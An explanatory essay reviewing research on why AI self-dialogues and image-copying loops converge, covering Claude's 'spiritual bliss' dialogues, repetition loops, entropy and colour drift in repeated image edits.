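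Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no prior at all could produce the same result. Suppose the model projects what it has seen, so that 7 heads in 10 flips becomes 70 in 100. The next ten flips might by luck give 8 heads, and the model would then predict 80. The number of heads in each set of ten wanders randomly until it reaches 0 or 10. After that, the model predicts all tails or all heads, every later flip matches the prediction, and the number never changes again. Cui and Yu call the result of this process a "false prior".

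One proposed test is to vary the chain's starting point. A chain of samplers should end with the same distribution from every start. In a chain that projects the data, the chance of ending at all heads should equal the starting share of heads, so a start of 7 heads in 10 should end at all heads 70% of the time. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini closely followed this second pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended with the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it centred on a fair coin. On the life-expectancy task, the start did not affect the final distribution for any of the models.

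Whether language models sample or pick therefore varies with the model and the task. GPT-4o mini also behaves differently from the pickers in the language studies. Those learners weigh the evidence against a prior, which is why their chains stop depending on where they started. GPT-4o mini chose whatever best fitted the latest flips, and its chains continued to reflect their starting point.

GPT-4o's results may be the most useful for understanding self-dialogue. Its coin chains ended near all heads from every start, which Cui and Yu traced to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads. Chains can therefore leave all tails but not all heads, so nearly all of them eventually end up at all heads. Someone who saw only the endings might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads. Similarly, a model could end every dialogue in bliss without any general pull toward it, if some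 small habit kept dialogues from settling anywhere else. Claude's reluctance to disagree with its partner might be such a habit, though no one has tested whether it has this effect.

### Chains of text

Coin flips and lifespans are single numbers, so studies in which models pass whole texts along a chain are closer to conversation. These studies suggest that loops often settle, though not always, and that where a loop settles can still depend on where it started.

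The telephone-game study by Perez and colleagues fits the default account fairly well, because every combination of model, instruction and text property seemed to converge on a fixed point. But they deliberately avoid saying that language models have priors, and they measure attraction separately for each property. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length, so a text's initial toxicity may stop affecting the loop's output long before its initial length does. The direction of change also varied by model. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, and longer with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o mini.

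Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after fine-tuning to see where the fixed points come from. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull toward low toxicity but didn't shift the fixed point for positivity much. This suggests that some of the positivity was there before fine-tuning, which counts slightly against Sam Bowman's suggestion that models learn their warmth in fine-tuning. However, these were 2024 models, and the researchers scored positivity with an automatic sentiment tool, which may miss the kind of warmth Bowman had in mind.

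In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran it through 50 steps under two instructions. One was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. The other was to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny measured how close the sentences were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

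Under the rewriting instruction, each sentence's similarity to the one before it was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. Under the negating instruction, similarity between neighbouring sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the chain never settled. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls whether a loop contracts or wanders.

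That conclusion is broad for one small model and one starting sentence, especially as Tacheny designed the two instructions to produce these results. A loop has a default only if it settles, and settles in a place that doesn't depend on where it started. Neither of Tacheny's chains did both. The rewriting chain stayed close to the original sentence because it was instructed to keep the meaning, so a different sentence would presumably have led it somewhere else. The other chain lost its connection to the starting sentence but never settled. Even so, the experiment shows that a loop's behaviour depends on both the model and the instruction. A self-dialogue that opens with "You have complete freedom" may have a different default from one that opens with a task.

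In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The temperature and the starting sentence both affected whether a chain became more or less varied.

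Chains can also get stuck for a long time without reaching a default. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid one word of a sentence and let BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, replace it. Over long runs, the sentences resembled BERT's training text in vocabulary and grammar, as they should if the chain reveals what the model has learned. But some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds, where one round is enough to replace every word. A phrase like "Papua New Guinea" is very stable because any two of its words almost guarantee the third. To free these chains, the researchers added a 1-in-1,000 chance per round of starting again from a blank sentence.

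Self-dialogues have no such restart. If two copies trade "Namaste" for the last ten turns, the transcript doesn't show whether they have reached the model's default or are stuck in the conversational equivalent of "Papua New Guinea".

### Where dialogue breaks the assumptions

The theory's convergence proof requires all learners to have the same prior. Self-dialogue meets this assumption better than human chains do, because two instances of one model have identical parameters. It fits the theory's other assumptions much less well.

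The next state of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, whereas a copy in a self-dialogue reads the whole transcript. Counting the transcript as the state doesn't make the theorem apply, because the theorem requires a chain that can move back and forth between its states, and a transcript only grows.

Kirby describes an experiment in which each person copied the previous person's abstract drawing. The drawings became steadily simpler when people copied from memory, but when they could see the drawing as they copied it, the drawings changed and stayed just as complex. Imperfect memory let the bias toward simplicity act at every step. In a self-dialogue, every earlier turn stays in the model's context, so the starting point should lose its influence more slowly.

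The full transcript could also have the opposite effect. After twenty blissful turns, the model's input is mostly blissful text, and the chance of returning to ordinary talk may be much lower than it was after the first. The two-state example keeps that chance at 0.005 throughout. If it shrinks with every blissful turn, the theme gradually becomes a sink, and an early random shift into it can determine how the conversation ends.

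The other large difference is that the speakers in a dialogue aren't trying to reproduce a message. In iterated learning, each learner infers the language behind the data and speaks it. A chatbot answers its partner, and a good answer usually adds something. We can extend the theory to dialogue by supposing that each copy infers what kind of conversation it is in and writes a suitable next message. The "continue" task in the telephone-game study comes closest to this, but it involves one text at a time and no partner.

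If bliss were Opus 4's prior in the strict sense, it should also appear much sooner. A learner who samples and hears something uninformative falls back on the prior immediately. The bland openings of Anthropic's dialogues give little indication of where the conversation should go, yet the first replies are polite and curious, with no mantras. One could answer that even a greeting is informative, since most conversations that begin with one are ordinary. A better defence is to drop the prior and keep only the stationary distribution. In the two-state example, bliss dominates because of the probabilities of entering and leaving it, even though the first reply is ordinary 95% of the time.

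The direct evidence that models fall back on something like a prior covers only single words. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that as the context gets vaguer, models from four families shift their predictions toward the raw frequency of words in their training text. This shift can't explain the bliss state, because the most frequent words are ones like "the" and "of", not "eternal", and because the context isn't vague by turn 30.

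The default account therefore explains how an opening could lose its influence better than it explains why this model moves into bliss more easily than out of it, which remains an open question. The simple version, in which the chances of each move are the same at the thirtieth turn as at the third, also doesn't explain the order of the stages. Under it, a conversation could jump straight from a greeting to silence, but the Opus 4 dialogues usually went through philosophy and gratitude first.

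## The case for stages and repetition: the conversation changes course

The order of the stages is also hard to explain by accumulation. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Bowman described very long runs that go from manic to peaceful to almost empty, with many blank turns and then something like a single candle emoji. Clara Collier objected that copies that exaggerate each other should grow ever more manic, not wind down.

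Fish replied that simple extrapolation would fail earlier as well, because the dialogues go through what Fish called "phase changes". The copies soon start a fairly normal discussion of consciousness, which becomes more and more speculative, then turns into manic bliss, and finally gives way to calm and silence. If each reply just reinforced the discussion of consciousness, the copies should end up in ever deeper philosophy. Ko and Geiping describe the endpoint as extreme vocabulary compression, which is hard to reconcile with two speakers encouraging each other to go further.

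A remark by Bowman suggests what might move a dialogue from one stage to the next. When models have a topic, Bowman said, they discuss it until they reach a natural stopping point, then become grateful for the conversation, and then converge on bliss. The thanks may therefore begin as a goodbye. That would fit Anthropic's test in which the copies could leave, since they typically left after the thanks and before any bliss. Copies that can't leave have to answer the goodbye, and the usual answer is another goodbye, often shorter. This explains the silence quite well, but not the ecstasy before it, since people who can't end a conversation don't usually start talking about cosmic unity.

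### A chain with more than two states

A longer version of the two-state chain can represent stages. Suppose a dialogue starts in ordinary talk and moves through philosophy, thanks and bliss to silence. At each turn it has a one-in-six chance of moving to the next stage, and it never moves back. With these invented numbers, a dialogue takes 24 turns on average to reach silence. Only 7% of dialogues get there within 10 turns, but 76% do within 30.

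This version explains why silence doesn't directly follow a greeting. It involves no gradual drift, because the average message stays the same within each stage. But it requires an explanation for four separate moves between stages, while accumulation requires only one per-turn bias. Researchers could look for abrupt shifts by aligning dialogues at the moment each one changes stage, not by turn number.

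A fixed order doesn't prove that each stage causes the next. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested voice models that listen and speak at the same time. In one conversation, the model spoke normally at first, was repeating a phrase by the sixth minute, fell silent around the ninth, and was talking gibberish by the thirteenth. The order alone doesn't show that the repetition led to the silence.

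The experiments point to separate causes for the repetition and for the silence and gibberish. Two of the models keep only the last few minutes of conversation in memory. When Kim and colleagues lengthened this window, silence and gibberish started later, roughly in proportion, but repetition did not. They traced the silence and gibberish to the loss of the first entry in the model's memory, and the repetition partly to the model's own recent words. Self-dialogues normally keep their early messages, so this cause of silence doesn't apply to Claude. But the bliss and the silence in Claude's dialogues could also have separate causes.

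### How repetition feeds itself

A language model is more likely to produce a phrase that has already appeared in its input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability of each word in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy whatever followed the same words last time, as a shortcut.

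According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the same effect occurs in models of up to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token is enough to trigger it.

Newer models can still get stuck repeating themselves on hard problems. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on competition maths problems. At a temperature of zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in loops in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that served as its teacher. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. When a loop did begin, the model's probabilities looked fairly normal at first, then became more concentrated with each repeat.

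Pipis and colleagues reproduced this growing confidence in a small model trained to find paths through a diagram. When one in 1,000 training examples went round in circles, the model behaved normally at first, but once it started looping, the probability of another lap rose toward 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A few repetitive texts in the training data, such as mantras and litanies, may therefore be enough to teach a model to continue a repetition once it has begun, though nobody has shown that Claude learned this from them.

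The path-finding model also suggests how a loop can start. Its training examples took the correct next step 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At a junction with five exits, a model that can't identify the correct one spreads the 70% over all five, giving each about 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable single move. Two copies of Claude with no task may be in a similar position, with many possible new subjects that are each less probable than another round of thanks. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models, especially smaller ones, fall back on repetition when they are uncertain about the next token. But this explanation works only if the model tends to take its most probable option. A model that samples would still try one of the exits 70% of the time.

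A model can start repeating its meaning before it starts repeating its words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of a looping reasoning model into 200 groups, based on the model's internal state at each sentence. The model kept returning to the same few groups in new wording before it began to repeat itself verbatim. Opus 4's dialogues look similar, with many rewordings of the same gratitude followed by an exchange of "Namaste".

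However, the same paper suggests that verbatim loops are not a general weakness of Claude. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, looped on about 7% of the 700 tasks that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. All of these loops repeated digits, such as the decimals of a square root, rather than statements.

Conversations can also fall into loops of statements without a friendly assistant. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two different base models, which had no assistant training and no obvious warmth to accumulate. Each model saw only the other's latest text. Of the conversations started from 50 opening sentences, 35 became repetitive within 50 replies (25 turns by the researchers' count). One began with train stations at night and ended in a list of local shops and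 services that the speaker likes to go to.

Self-reinforcing repetition can explain why a dialogue stays in its last stage, but it explains less easily why the dialogue leaves the earlier ones, since the same process should also keep it on philosophy. The finding that probable sentences reinforce themselves more strongly offers a partial answer. Once two speakers are exchanging thanks, "Namaste" is much easier to predict than an original paragraph about holograms, so repetition should take hold much faster. The conversation would then keep changing until it reached lines that are easy to repeat.

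### Two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Loops also form when a model can't see its earlier outputs. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a human-written sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The English test used 1,000 sentences. The chains tended to alternate between two versions, even though a sentence can be reworded in many ways. When GPT-4o mini rewrote a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster, the ninth version nearly matched the seventh, while the eighth made the same point in other words.

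Wang and colleagues scored each chain by how closely its texts matched those from two rounds earlier, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. For comparison, a paragraph and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

The cycles make sense because a paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the text changes every round, but if B is the model's most likely rewording of A, then A is often its most likely rewording of B. As the rounds went on, each text became easier to predict from both the one before it and the one after it. The same cycles appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth.

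The researchers tried several ways to break the cycle:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Versions differ more, but the cycle remains; still higher settings produce nonsense |
| One of four prompts at random each round | Cycle remains |
| Four models taking turns | Cycle remains |
| A prompt that demands more varied grammar | Score falls from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Synonyms put into 5% of the text each round | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.73 |
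| Words swapped around in 5% of the text each round | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Showing the model the previous version as well, and requiring a text that differs from both | The cycle has three steps instead of two |

The last row matters most for self-dialogue, where each copy can see the whole transcript. More memory lengthened the cycle but didn't end it. It is unclear whether that still holds with thirty messages in view.

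The design also favours cycles. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, so the chain behaved like the learners who pick the most probable language. When they passed on a random candidate instead, the cycles weakened. Conversation is also less reversible than paraphrasing, since a reply usually doesn't restate the message it answers. The part of the Opus 4 dialogues most like paraphrasing is the closing exchange of blessings, where each message more or less restates the last. The chains never changed the subject, so we can learn little from them about how a dialogue reaches that exchange.

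### Silence as the end of falling entropy

Another explanation tries to cover the whole sequence with a single quantity. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero.

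Under this proposal, entropy falls throughout a self-dialogue. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token well. As the two copies come to share a topic, a tone and a way of building sentences, each message becomes easier to predict from the ones before it. Eventually nothing unpredictable is left to say, and the copies repeat themselves or go quiet. Spirituality, on this account, is only the way they reach this state, because human writing ties it so closely to harmony and unity. Many of Opus 4's favourite words, such as "always", "every" and "eternal", leave little room for a follow-up.

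This answers Collier neatly, because the manic stage and the silence become two points on the same downward path. It also makes predictions that researchers could check:

- **Token entropy should fall steadily from turn to turn.** This is untested for Claude. Researchers have measured the entropy of the words in finished transcripts, but that shows how varied the vocabulary is, not how certain the model was.
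- **Spiritual words should lie closer than mathematical words to words for coherence in the model's internal representations.** This is untested.
- **The favourite words of the bliss state should cluster near words like "silence" and "completeness".** This is also untested, although anyone with a public tool for comparing word meanings could make a start.

The theoretical argument has a gap, because training does not favour predictable conversations over unpredictable ones. It penalizes a model for assigning low probability to human text, so the best score goes to a model whose probabilities match how often each word follows in that text. If people follow some phrase with four different words equally often, the ideal model gives each a probability of 25%. The fall in entropy would need another cause, and self-reinforcing repetition is the obvious candidate. *LoopGuard* (2026), summarizing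 recent work, describes repetition as a low-entropy state that reinforces itself and is hard to escape.

Evidence from other loops is mixed. In the paraphrasing chains, the models' uncertainty fell over the rounds and then leveled off. In the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied, it dropped abruptly when a loop began. Just before the loop, the text had unusually many words like "But" and "Wait", which mark points of high uncertainty. If self-dialogues behave like those reasoning models, entropy could stay level or even rise for twenty turns and then collapse, which would fit the stage account better than a steady fall would.

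Conversations can also narrow in meaning without falling silent. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three instances of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and repeated this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. New words kept appearing, but the meaning settled into a narrow range close to where it had started. A memory system kept feeding old exchanges back to the speakers, which may have held them near their starting point. Still, these conversations continued far longer than Anthropic's despite the loss of variety in meaning.

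Even a confirmed fall in entropy wouldn't fully explain the silence, because a page of identical spiral emoji is about as predictable as a blank one. Under the proposal, a dialogue could end in either.

### Can accumulation explain the silence?

Defenders of accumulation could answer Collier in several ways. One is that silence lies at the far end of the same scale. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander already describes a slight spiritual bias leading to "bliss and emptiness", and much religious writing ranks stillness above joy. Bowman noticed a resemblance to the jhanas, a series of meditative states that some people describe as moving from manic joy to calm, though he suspected a coincidence or something more general. If this is right, Collier's objection applies to a bias toward warmth but not to a spiritual one. But this answer doesn't explain why conversations between less mystical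 models also run out of new content, as when GPT-5.2 falls into verbatim loops.

Several tilts may also act at once. Suppose each reply is 5 points warmer than the last message and 10% shorter. Starting from a neutral message of 150 words, the dialogue reaches maximum warmth at turn 20, when messages are about 18 words long. By turn 30 they are about 6 words long. The conversation becomes ecstatic and then nearly silent, although the tilts stay the same throughout. A tilt toward statements that are harder to contradict, one of the candidates in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, would have a similar effect.

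Some evidence suggests that several properties shift together. Kong and colleagues compared the first and last 30 rounds of conversations between instances of four models. All four models moved from making statements toward asking questions. Three became warmer, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. The shift toward questions fits poorly with the idea that speakers grow steadily more confident, though questions are also hard to contradict.

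But with the brevity tilt in the example, messages would shrink from the first reply and reach about 52 words by turn 10. Judging from a few excerpts, the messages in Anthropic's sample dialogue seem to shorten only near the end. Chat models also tend to answer a one-line question with several paragraphs, so a general tilt toward brevity seems unlikely. The tilt would have to appear only after the conversation had reached a certain point.

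The remaining reply is that one bias takes over when another reaches its ceiling, so the copies start to get quieter when they can't get any warmer. This matches the order of events, but biases that simply add up don't take over from one another. A bias toward quiet that was there from the start should have been shortening the messages all along. If it starts only when warmth peaks, then the peak triggers a new kind of behaviour, which is what a stage account claims.

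With enough biases, each with its own size, starting point and ceiling, an explanation based on accumulation can fit almost any path after the fact. To predict anything, its supporters have to name the biases and measure them before looking at how the dialogues end. For instance, researchers could take messages from many points in old transcripts, have a fresh copy of the model answer each one with the preceding conversation in view, and record the average change in warmth and length. If the changes are about the same everywhere and add up to the path that dialogues take, ordinary accumulation is enough to explain it. If replies get longer during the philosophical discussion and start to shrink only after the exchange of thanks, the conversation has changed course.

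## Are image loops a fair comparison?

Scott Alexander begins his argument about Claude's spiritual bliss by asking why ChatGPT so often ends up with a caricature of a black person when it repeatedly copies a photograph. This is an **image loop**, a process in which a model repeatedly copies, edits, or describes and redraws its own last image. Alexander reasons that if a slight bias in each copy explains the caricatures, a slight bias in each reply could explain the bliss. The analogy depends on this explanation of the caricatures, but there is a serious alternative explanation.

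### Copies of copies

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator based on its GPT-4o model. Within days, a user on X asked it for an exact replica of a photograph of a friend, then fed each result back in with the same request. According to Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025), over 74 copies the pale, curly-haired friend turned into a dark-skinned, heavier woman resting her head on her hands.

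A month later, Gene Kogan posted a variation. He started from the "Distracted Boyfriend" meme, a stock photo of a man turning to look at a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him, and repeatedly asked for the same photo five seconds into the future. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first frames plausibly continued the scene, but hundreds of frames later everyone was a "monstrous caricatured black person" and everything else in the picture had disappeared. Know Your Meme describes the people at the end of the video as short, brown and Asian-looking, so viewers agree that the people became darker but disagree about what the final pictures show.

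Alexander considers the "five seconds" request a distraction, because plain copying ends the same way. ChatGPT can't reproduce a picture exactly, so it draws a close copy with small errors, which Alexander suggests lean slightly toward "diversity" in the modern Western sense. In his account, early image models drew ten white people when asked for ten people, because they always chose the most likely option, even at 51% to 49%. (The learners who pick the most probable language do the same.) Companies then pushed in the other direction, at first so clumsily that Google's Gemini drew black Vikings, and later more subtly. Alexander also allows that models may have absorbed the bias from their training data without companies pushing them.

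On this account, the bias has produced a black person after about a hundred copies, and it can then only exaggerate the person's features. This last step is the weakest, because a preference for showing minorities is satisfied once the picture shows one. Getting from a portrait to a caricature requires a tendency to exaggerate whatever is prominent, which is the case of *a* above 1 in the worked example and has nothing to do with diversity. One of Alexander's readers suggested that this tendency arises because anyone who reduces a picture to its key features and then redraws it will overemphasize them, as children do when they draw people with big heads and hands. The same exaggeration should occur with any subject.

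The endings also vary more than the best-known examples suggest. TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* reports a chain of 101 copies that started from a picture of the actor Dwayne Johnson and ended in abstract art, which a diversity bias doesn't predict. People mostly share chains that are funny or shocking, so nobody knows how often each ending occurs.

### A tint that builds up

The rival explanation is that ChatGPT makes every picture slightly darker and yellower. Several readers on Astral Codex Ten proposed this, and one tested it with a picture of a tree. Over repeated copies, the daylight turned to sunset, then the whole image turned brown and eventually almost black. The reader noticed that finished images looked warmer than the nearly complete previews, and guessed that OpenAI applies a filter at the end.

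*Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, a blog post by Freepik, which sells image tools, measured the tint in GPT-4o's copies of a set of reference images. Average red, green and blue values were all slightly lower in the copies, and blue fell most, which makes a picture look yellow. Adding a fixed amount back to each colour, such as 12 points of blue and 5 of red, over-corrected some images and under-corrected others. Multiplying each colour by a constant worked better, which suggests that each copy loses a percentage of each colour rather than a fixed amount.

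We can use this to estimate what a loop would do. Suppose a picture starts with average red and blue values of 150 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the first copy loses 5 points of red and 12 of blue. If every copy keeps the same proportions, about 97% of the red and 92% of the blue, then after 10 copies red is at 107 and blue at 65, and the picture looks brownish. After 30 copies they are at 54 and 12, and the picture is close to black. The tree also turned brownish and then nearly black.

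In the equation from the worked example, this is a loop with *a* below 1 and no tilt (*b* = 0). Its restoring pull is toward zero, which is black on this scale. A loop can therefore reach an extreme because its resting point is there, and someone watching the pictures get steadily darker would have trouble telling this apart from a bias that adds up.

A tint alone doesn't change the shape of a face, but another reader suggested how it could lead to such a change. If the model associates slightly darker skin with a different ethnic background, it will draw features to match. On this account, the colour error builds up and alters the features without the model having any preference about people. This still doesn't explain why the friend in the first chain gained weight. The two explanations can both be right, since a diversity bias and a tint would push skin colour in the same direction.

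### Separating the tint from the bias

The obvious test is to correct the colours after every copy and see whether the faces still change. Nobody seems to have run it on the 2025 version of ChatGPT, but *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on other image editors. In these editors, an autoencoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, a diffusion transformer edits the grid, and the autoencoder expands it back into a picture. The researchers requested "no change" edits for ten rounds and ran the autoencoder and the transformer separately to see which caused the drift.

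The transformer caused most of the drift in colour, tone and overall structure, and this drift accumulated from round to round. The autoencoder's repeated compression, which many people had blamed, also added errors, but these were fairly stable and affected coarse and fine detail about equally. The autoencoder even seemed to limit the colour drift a little.

Wang and colleagues then added a correction after each round, which moved the average and spread of the coarse features back toward those of earlier rounds. The table shows the results for photographs edited with FLUX.2, an openly available model. The scores measure visible change after ten rounds, and 0 means no change.

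| Photographs of | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Buildings | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Scenery | 0.43 | 0.25 |

FLUX.2 drifted at least as much on buildings and scenery as on creatures, so most of its drift can't come from a preference about people. Correcting colour and tone removed a third to a half of that drift. The same correction barely reduced Seedream 4.0's drift on this measure, so other models may drift for other reasons.

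Evidence about how image models depict people points away from a general diversity bias. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open image editors 84 portraits and 20 requests, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. According to two AI judges, 62 to 71% of the edited pictures had lighter skin than the original, and the share was highest for Indian and Black people. Human raters saw a much smaller shift. For FLUX.2, their average rating was 3.22 on a scale where 3 means no change, compared with 3.64 from the AI judges. The study tested single edits, but if the shift accumulated, these editors would make people paler with every round.

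New images generated from text show a similar bias. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) requested 3,200 images from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with prompts like "a person, photorealistic", and more than 96% showed white people. Neither study tested the model behind the 2025 chains, which may have had a diversity bias that these models lack. But that bias has only been inferred from the chains' final images, which it is supposed to explain, whereas anyone who compared the colours could see the model's tint.

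### Newer models still drift

The effect seen in the 2025 chains is not limited to one product. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to "Produce an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations", 100 times in a row. They used 12 starting pictures, including a skyscraper, a peacock feather and a plate of potstickers, and repeated each chain five times. They left out realistic human faces because distorted faces are unpleasant to look at. Noise became obvious after 5 to 10 copies, and some pictures took on a green tint.

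Some of the changes were simplifications. One starting picture was a grid of cartoon heads whose eyes blended red, orange, purple and blue, and within five copies only red and blue were left. Telling the model to remove noise didn't help. The summaries of its reasoning often included confident statements that the copy was accurate, and the first mention of visible flaws came, on average, only after 20 to 37 copies, depending on the picture.

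Tang and colleagues also ran 20-copy chains with three other models, and each made different errors. Nano Banana 2 Fast drew wrinkles along the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 scattered dots over them, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects from one side of the picture on the other. Self-dialogues also end differently depending on the model, but in the image loops, at least, people wouldn't attribute such differences to the models' preferences.

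The image models of autumn 2026 still drifted. *MTEdit* (2026) reports on eight successive edits to each of 5,000 images. GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite had similar quality scores after the first edit, and all three scores had fallen substantially by the eighth. In *ConserveEdit* (2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues show a Qwen editor gradually zooming in on a scene and repainting it. Both teams propose remedies, so they have a reason to highlight the problem, but many others have found it too.

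The problem also seems fixable. *ACEdit* (2026) tested a smaller FLUX.2 model on 20-step sequences in which most steps were instructions to leave the image unchanged. The original model accumulated colour shifts and lost detail. After further training for stability, it drifted less and could still follow instructions. Drift is therefore a property of particular models rather than of loops in general.

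*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose the same edit, applied to two slightly different pictures, leaves them at most *L* times as far apart as before. If each edit also adds an error of at most *e*, the total error after *n* edits is at most

*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

*L* plays the same role as the carry-over *a* in the worked example, so the total levels off when *L* is below 1 and can grow faster and faster when it is above 1. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the errors may partly cancel.

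It is less clear whether the copies just get worse or move toward a particular kind of image. *Agent Banana* (2026) argues that parts of a picture nobody asked to edit gradually take on the textures and style the model tends to produce, which would mean the copies move toward a default. Dots and static noise are harder to describe as a preferred style, though a loop could still settle on them.

The art project *The purple coincidence* repeatedly ran the image-variation version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on its own output without a text prompt. Whatever the starting picture, the images turned into a purple, noisy texture within a few rounds. This convergence fits the default account, but purple noise was hardly the most common kind of image in Stable Diffusion's training data. A default can be an accident of how a model works, so we should be cautious about treating bliss as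 a sign of what Claude has learned to value.

### Describing and redrawing

Another kind of image loop turns each picture into a written description and draws the next picture from it. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published the largest such experiment in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a short prompt, a second model, LLaVA, described the picture, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new one from the description. The main experiment consisted of 700 chains of 100 rounds each, with seven temperature settings. A search algorithm chose 100 prompts of up to 30 words to be as varied in theme as possible.

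Almost regardless of the prompt, the chains ended in one of 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, sports scenes, cities at night, rustic buildings and palatial rooms. Hintze and colleagues called the results "visual elevator music". Milton's summary, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, describes a chain that began with a prompt about a prime minister poring over strategy documents and trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

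The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers raised the temperature, lengthened the prompts, or replaced the models with four other image generators and four other describers. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that the pictures usually changed gradually toward a motif, with a few abrupt shifts. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, most chains settled by about round 100 and then varied only slightly, but a few jumped to a different motif several hundred rounds later.

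This is strong evidence for the default account. Very different openings led to a small set of endings, and a cathedral that stayed in the loop for hundreds of rounds didn't keep getting more cathedral-like. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. The motifs are generic rather than extreme, though storms and palaces are more dramatic than the average photo. One of Alexander's readers had predicted this kind of ending, saying that an unusual teapot, copied often enough, should turn into the plainest white china teapot imaginable.

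Because chains can jump to a new motif late, the mix of motifs at round 100 could be quite different from the long-run mix. If a settled chain leaves its motif once in 400 rounds on average, only about 22% of chains will leave within any given 100 rounds, so the mix at round 100 would mostly reflect where chains first settled. The opening may also influence which motif a chain reaches. The prime minister's chain began with an indoor subject and ended indoors, although one example can't tell us much. Hintze says it isn't clear whether some motifs are more stable than others, or whether chains visit them in a regular order, as a stage account would predict.

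In *'Visual elevator music'* (2026), Elgammal points out that details get lost whenever anyone describes a picture or draws from a description. After many conversions, only the most stable elements survive, whether people or machines do the converting. We would therefore expect any such loop to lose the original subject, and the models' own tendencies show up in what replaces it.

An earlier study, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Conde, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), found no convergence. It ran 60 photographs through 40 rounds in which GPT-4o described a picture and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generated a new one from the description. Only 40% of the final pictures still contained their original subject, and fire hydrants vanished much more easily than people or trains. But successive pictures didn't become more alike over time, and neither did pictures from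 different chains.

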